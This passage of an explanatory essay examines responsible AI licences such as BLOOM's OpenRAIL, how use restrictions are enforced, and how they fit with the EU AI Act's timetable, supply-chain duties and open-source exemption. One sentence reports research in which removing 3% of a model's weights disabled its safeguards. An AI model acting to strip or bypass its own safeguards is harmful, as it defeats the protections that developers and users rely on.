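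A permissive licence on its own may still mislead people. Someone who finds a chatbot project under the MIT licence could reasonably assume that any use is allowed, and never look up the terms of the model inside it. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that programmers choose permissive licences out of convenience and because they know little about licensing, but they didn't ask any programmers. Their software found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of these programmers could have avoided the problem without giving up the model. The comparison with copyleft somewhat supports Muñoz Ferrandis's belief that a familiar licence can carry a norm, though even with copyleft, three-quarters of the links lost it. People who build on copyleft models may also already favour copyleft.

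It is harder to find out whether users obey the restrictions. The tools for checking are "severely lacking", according to the 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues. A code scanner can detect that a project uses a model with a RAIL, but it usually can't detect that a clinic is asking the model for diagnoses. Large companies might be able to track how people use their models, but academics and small organisations, who made many of the licences in the generator, mostly can't.

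McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum where people could report violations. They also discuss fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its output. A watermark might show that a fake photograph came from a particular model, but the licensor would still have to find out who made it. McDuff and colleagues expect some developers to try instead to disable a model's abilities in forbidden areas before releasing it. If that lasted, it would restrict even people who never read the licence. But Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights was enough to disable its safeguards.

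## How licences fit with the EU AI Act

The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act in 2022, when Muñoz Ferrandis and Pistilli told Analytics India Magazine that AI needed governance tools "now, not in 3-4 years' time". The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Some apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. Others concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers.

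In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and credit, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
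| August 2026 | Transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Two further bans |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The forecast of three to four years was about right for general-purpose models but too optimistic for high-risk systems, where the wait will be five to six years. The delay strengthens the case for an interim measure, but a licence is only a partial substitute for the Act.

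Suppose a company uses BLOOM to build a tool that interprets blood tests. The BLOOM licence has forbidden this use since May 2022. If the tool is a medical device, the Act's high-risk duties won't apply to it until August 2028, although Europe's ordinary rules for medical devices already do. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes what the makers of high-risk systems will have to do, including managing risks, keeping logs and achieving an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act allows a company that meets these duties to sell its tool, but the BLOOM licence forbids the tool however well the company has tested it. A careful company will therefore probably choose a model with other terms, and BLOOM's licence won't protect that company's patients.

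A licence also binds only people who accept it, and it doesn't give a misdiagnosed patient a regulator to turn to. Under the Act, the company will have to report serious incidents to a national authority, regardless of its contracts.

One of the bans that took effect in December 2026 covers "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Stable Diffusion's licence appears to have forbidden such images for years, but no developer was known to have sued over them. The law now gives public authorities a power that licensors already had in theory.

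### What he hoped the Act would contain

Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) wrote *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* a year before the Act entered into force, just after Hugging Face had joined GitHub, Creative Commons and others in asking for clearer treatment of open source. He argued that lawmakers should build on tools that AI developers already used. He thought that a good model card could supply much of the information the Act would require, and he pointed to RegCheck, an experiment in using model cards to automate compliance. He also expected new licences to pass compliance duties along the supply chain. He wrote that BigCode's licence was already moving that way because it required people who shared the model to share documentation too.

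The final Act recommends model cards but doesn't require them. In *Recital 89*, a passage from the Act's preamble on the EU's official AI Act Service Desk website, lawmakers encourage developers of open-source components to follow "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". The passage excludes general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover BLOOM. The Act has a separate list of what to document for those models. A developer could put much of that information in a model card, but an ordinary card won't necessarily be enough.

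Muñoz Ferrandis suggested that "high-quality" model cards could help with Annex IV, the Act's list of technical documentation for high-risk systems. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against that list. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information about safety and interpretability. This is consistent with his claim about high-quality cards, but it means most developers would have to write much better ones.

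The final Act exempts many open models from its documentation duties, although Muñoz Ferrandis had called documentation "much needed". The European Parliament's draft would have given no exemption to open foundation models, the large models that the final Act covers under its general-purpose rules. He worried that some of the proposed duties, such as setting up a quality management system, would be too expensive for small companies and research labs, but he did not object to documentation.

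### Contracts along the supply chain

The 2023 column also mentioned the Parliament's proposal for voluntary standard contract clauses to govern how companies in the AI supply chain share information. The final version is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments. Under paragraph 4, the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component for it must agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

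This partly answers his earlier question about whether the developer of an open model used to help run a power station would have to share information with the operator. The final text applies this duty to the developer if the model is general-purpose. But developers who publish weights on Hugging Face usually don't know who has downloaded them, so they can't sign agreements with those users. Schnurr proposes that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the maker about the high-risk system. Under his proposal, most developers of open models would not have to share information with the power station's operator. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include technology companies, and Apple and Microsoft supported the series, although he is solely responsible for the paper's conclusions.

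Under the same paragraph, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, "may develop and recommend voluntary model terms" for these agreements. In June 2026 Schnurr still described the terms as a future development, and the Office does not appear to have issued any since.

The EU does have template clauses for public bodies that buy AI systems, but they serve another purpose. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. A group of procurement specialists released the current clauses in March 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that public bodies don't have to use them.

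The OECD article usually credited to Muñoz Ferrandis suggested that governments use RAILs in areas including procurement, publicly funded research and official guidance on licensing. Procurement seems the weakest of these. A government that buys an AI system is the licensee, so a RAIL would mostly limit what the government may do with it. That could be valuable if the buyer is a police force, but buyers usually want promises from the seller. Research is more promising, because a government that pays for a model's training can make a RAIL a condition of the funding. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and chose a RAIL for the model, though no law required one.

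Article 25 also gives some use restrictions a direct legal effect. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help it comply. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it stated plainly, for instance in its licence, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

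This is probably the closest link between the Act and licences like those he promotes, and it mainly protects the provider. A company that ignores the restriction becomes responsible for the high-risk system and must make it safe without the provider's help. The existing OpenRAILs may not trigger the rule, because the rule covers AI systems while most of these licences cover models, and because BLOOM's list forbids particular uses without excluding high-risk systems as a class.

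Schnurr would let suppliers of models and other components rule out high-risk uses in the same way, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it. Without that exception, a supplier could forbid medical uses in its terms while selling to hospitals.

The Act also requires some providers to tell others about their use restrictions. The documentation that a general-purpose model's provider gives to companies building on it must include "the acceptable use policies applicable", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII*. The separate file for regulators must also list these policies and the licence, according to SpringLex's *Annex 11*, an unofficial copy of the text. Providers don't need to have such a policy, and companies that receive one don't have to impose it on their own customers. Still, the duty could help where users are unlikely to find the policy, as with Alibaba's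 Qwen models. But most of those have an open-source licence, and the Act exempts many open-source models from this duty.

### Whether an OpenRAIL is open source under the Act

The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on fields of use, and the RAIL Initiative accepts that its licences don't meet it. Muñoz Ferrandis used "open source AI" loosely in his August 2023 column, for simplicity, and said he was not trying to define "open". The word matters more under the Act, because the provider of a general-purpose model with a "free and open-source licence" can skip both sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

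To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and can't charge for the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models that pose a systemic risk don't qualify, and the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

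The Act doesn't say whether a licence with use restrictions can be "free and open-source". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this in paragraphs 80 to 84, and the first and last of these are hard to reconcile:

- Paragraph 80 says that a licence should allow use without restrictions, apart from those that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms.
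- Paragraphs 81 and 82 require the freedom to modify the model and pass it on. Recipients should be able to choose different terms for their own versions, including proprietary ones.
- Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence, such as a limit to research or a requirement for extra permission above a certain number of users.
- Paragraph 84 says that a licence must generally permit any purpose, but may contain "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

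Read alone, paragraph 80 would exclude every OpenRAIL. Paragraph 84 is most sensibly read as an exception to it, which would make the Commission's idea of open source broader than the Open Source Initiative's. Whether an OpenRAIL qualifies then depends on its individual clauses. This part of the guidelines doesn't discuss OpenRAILs, so the following is an analysis of how some of BLOOM's clauses might be treated.

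The ban on giving medical advice and interpreting medical results has the best chance. It names a domain, applies to everyone and addresses an obvious danger to health. Its weak point is proportionality, because it also covers a version of the model that a hospital has retrained, tested and put under a doctor's supervision. A ban on *unsupervised* medical advice would be safer.

The ban on using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" is more doubtful. Harassment can violate fundamental rights, but the clause may also cover ordinary criticism, and its wording is neither specific nor very objective.

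The clause on labelling machine-written text would probably fail the test in paragraph 84, which concerns the danger of a particular use. The clause applies to any published text, including a birthday poem, and an unlabelled poem poses no significant risk to anyone. The Act has transparency rules of its own, which a licensor could cite in reply, but a legal duty to label some content doesn't make every unlabelled text dangerous.

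The flow-down clause should be acceptable if the restrictions it passes on are themselves acceptable. OpenRAILs let people choose their own terms for everything else, which is roughly what paragraph 82 requires.

The guidelines don't specify whether one bad clause disqualifies the whole licence. Since the exemption depends on the licence, a cautious developer would assume it does and prepare the documentation anyway. The wording also favours short lists of restrictions that respond to known dangers of a particular model. That fits Muñoz Ferrandis's original idea that restrictions should follow from what a model can and can't do, but fits the long, general lists in actual OpenRAILs much less well.

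None of this is settled law. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has had little time to do so, because the Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026. The guidelines' wording may also have changed, since Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite them under a later document number than the July 2025 text.

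### A gap that a contract can fill

A contract can require documentation where the Act doesn't. Suppose a company uses a small amount of computing power to adapt BigCode's StarCoder to its own programming tools, then publishes the result. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, people who modify a general-purpose model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few modifications come close to this, so the company would not have to document its changes under the rules for general-purpose models.

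BigCode's licence requires the company to do so anyway. If it leaves out that its version now produces insecure code in some languages, BigCode could object even though the regulator could not.

A licence can't close the whole gap, because it places duties on licensees and not on the developer who wrote it. If the original developer is exempt under the Act and publishes a poor model card, the licence gives nobody a right to a better one. The documentation clause might even weaken the developer's claim to the exemption, since the guidelines allow only "limited conditions" on redistributing a model. That would be odd, because the European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open models.

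### What developers write about the Act

Most people who publish on Hugging Face don't mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the site's public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the site) created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They searched more than four million documentation cards, one million discussions and 73 million commits, which are records of changes to files. Two people read every match and discarded the irrelevant ones. Many of those were about Arosi, a language with the code "aia".

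They were left with 1,567 records: 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one card in 3,000 mentioned the Act. Of those that did, around 81% contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied. Others told users in the EU that the Act applied to them, or classified the system as possibly high-risk. The statements mostly concerned who was responsible for compliance, with little detail about how anyone had achieved it.

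One card described its licence as a way of "ensuring compliance" with copyright, data protection and the AI Act. This is close to what Muñoz Ferrandis expected licences to do, but a licence can't ensure compliance by itself. Somebody still has to write the training-data summary and check the copyright position.

Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One owner argued that the model fell below the Act's threshold of 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model. That threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and is only indicative.

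Discussions were no better for policing compliance. Fifteen of the 41 alleged a violation, but the same user had opened ten of these, and other people reported that user as spam in three of them. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion said they had withdrawn versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. This suggests the law can affect what a developer offers without a lawsuit, though it does nothing about copies people have already downloaded.

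The study counts explicit mentions of the Act in English and does not measure compliance. A developer may publish everything the Act requires without naming it, or claim to comply without doing so. Many model owners may also believe they are exempt because their models are open. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect this belief is often wrong, since many repositories lack a model card or a licence. The study also doesn't separate models with RAILs from the others, so it can't show whether these licences make their users more aware of the law.

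Muñoz Ferrandis hoped that developers would build their own compliance tools, and on a small scale they have. Of the 171 Hugging Face Spaces whose cards mentioned the Act, 75 offered some way to check or support compliance, and one tool reviewed model cards for completeness. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to build such checks into the site and warn owners when required documentation is missing, so that compliance depends less on each developer's initiative.
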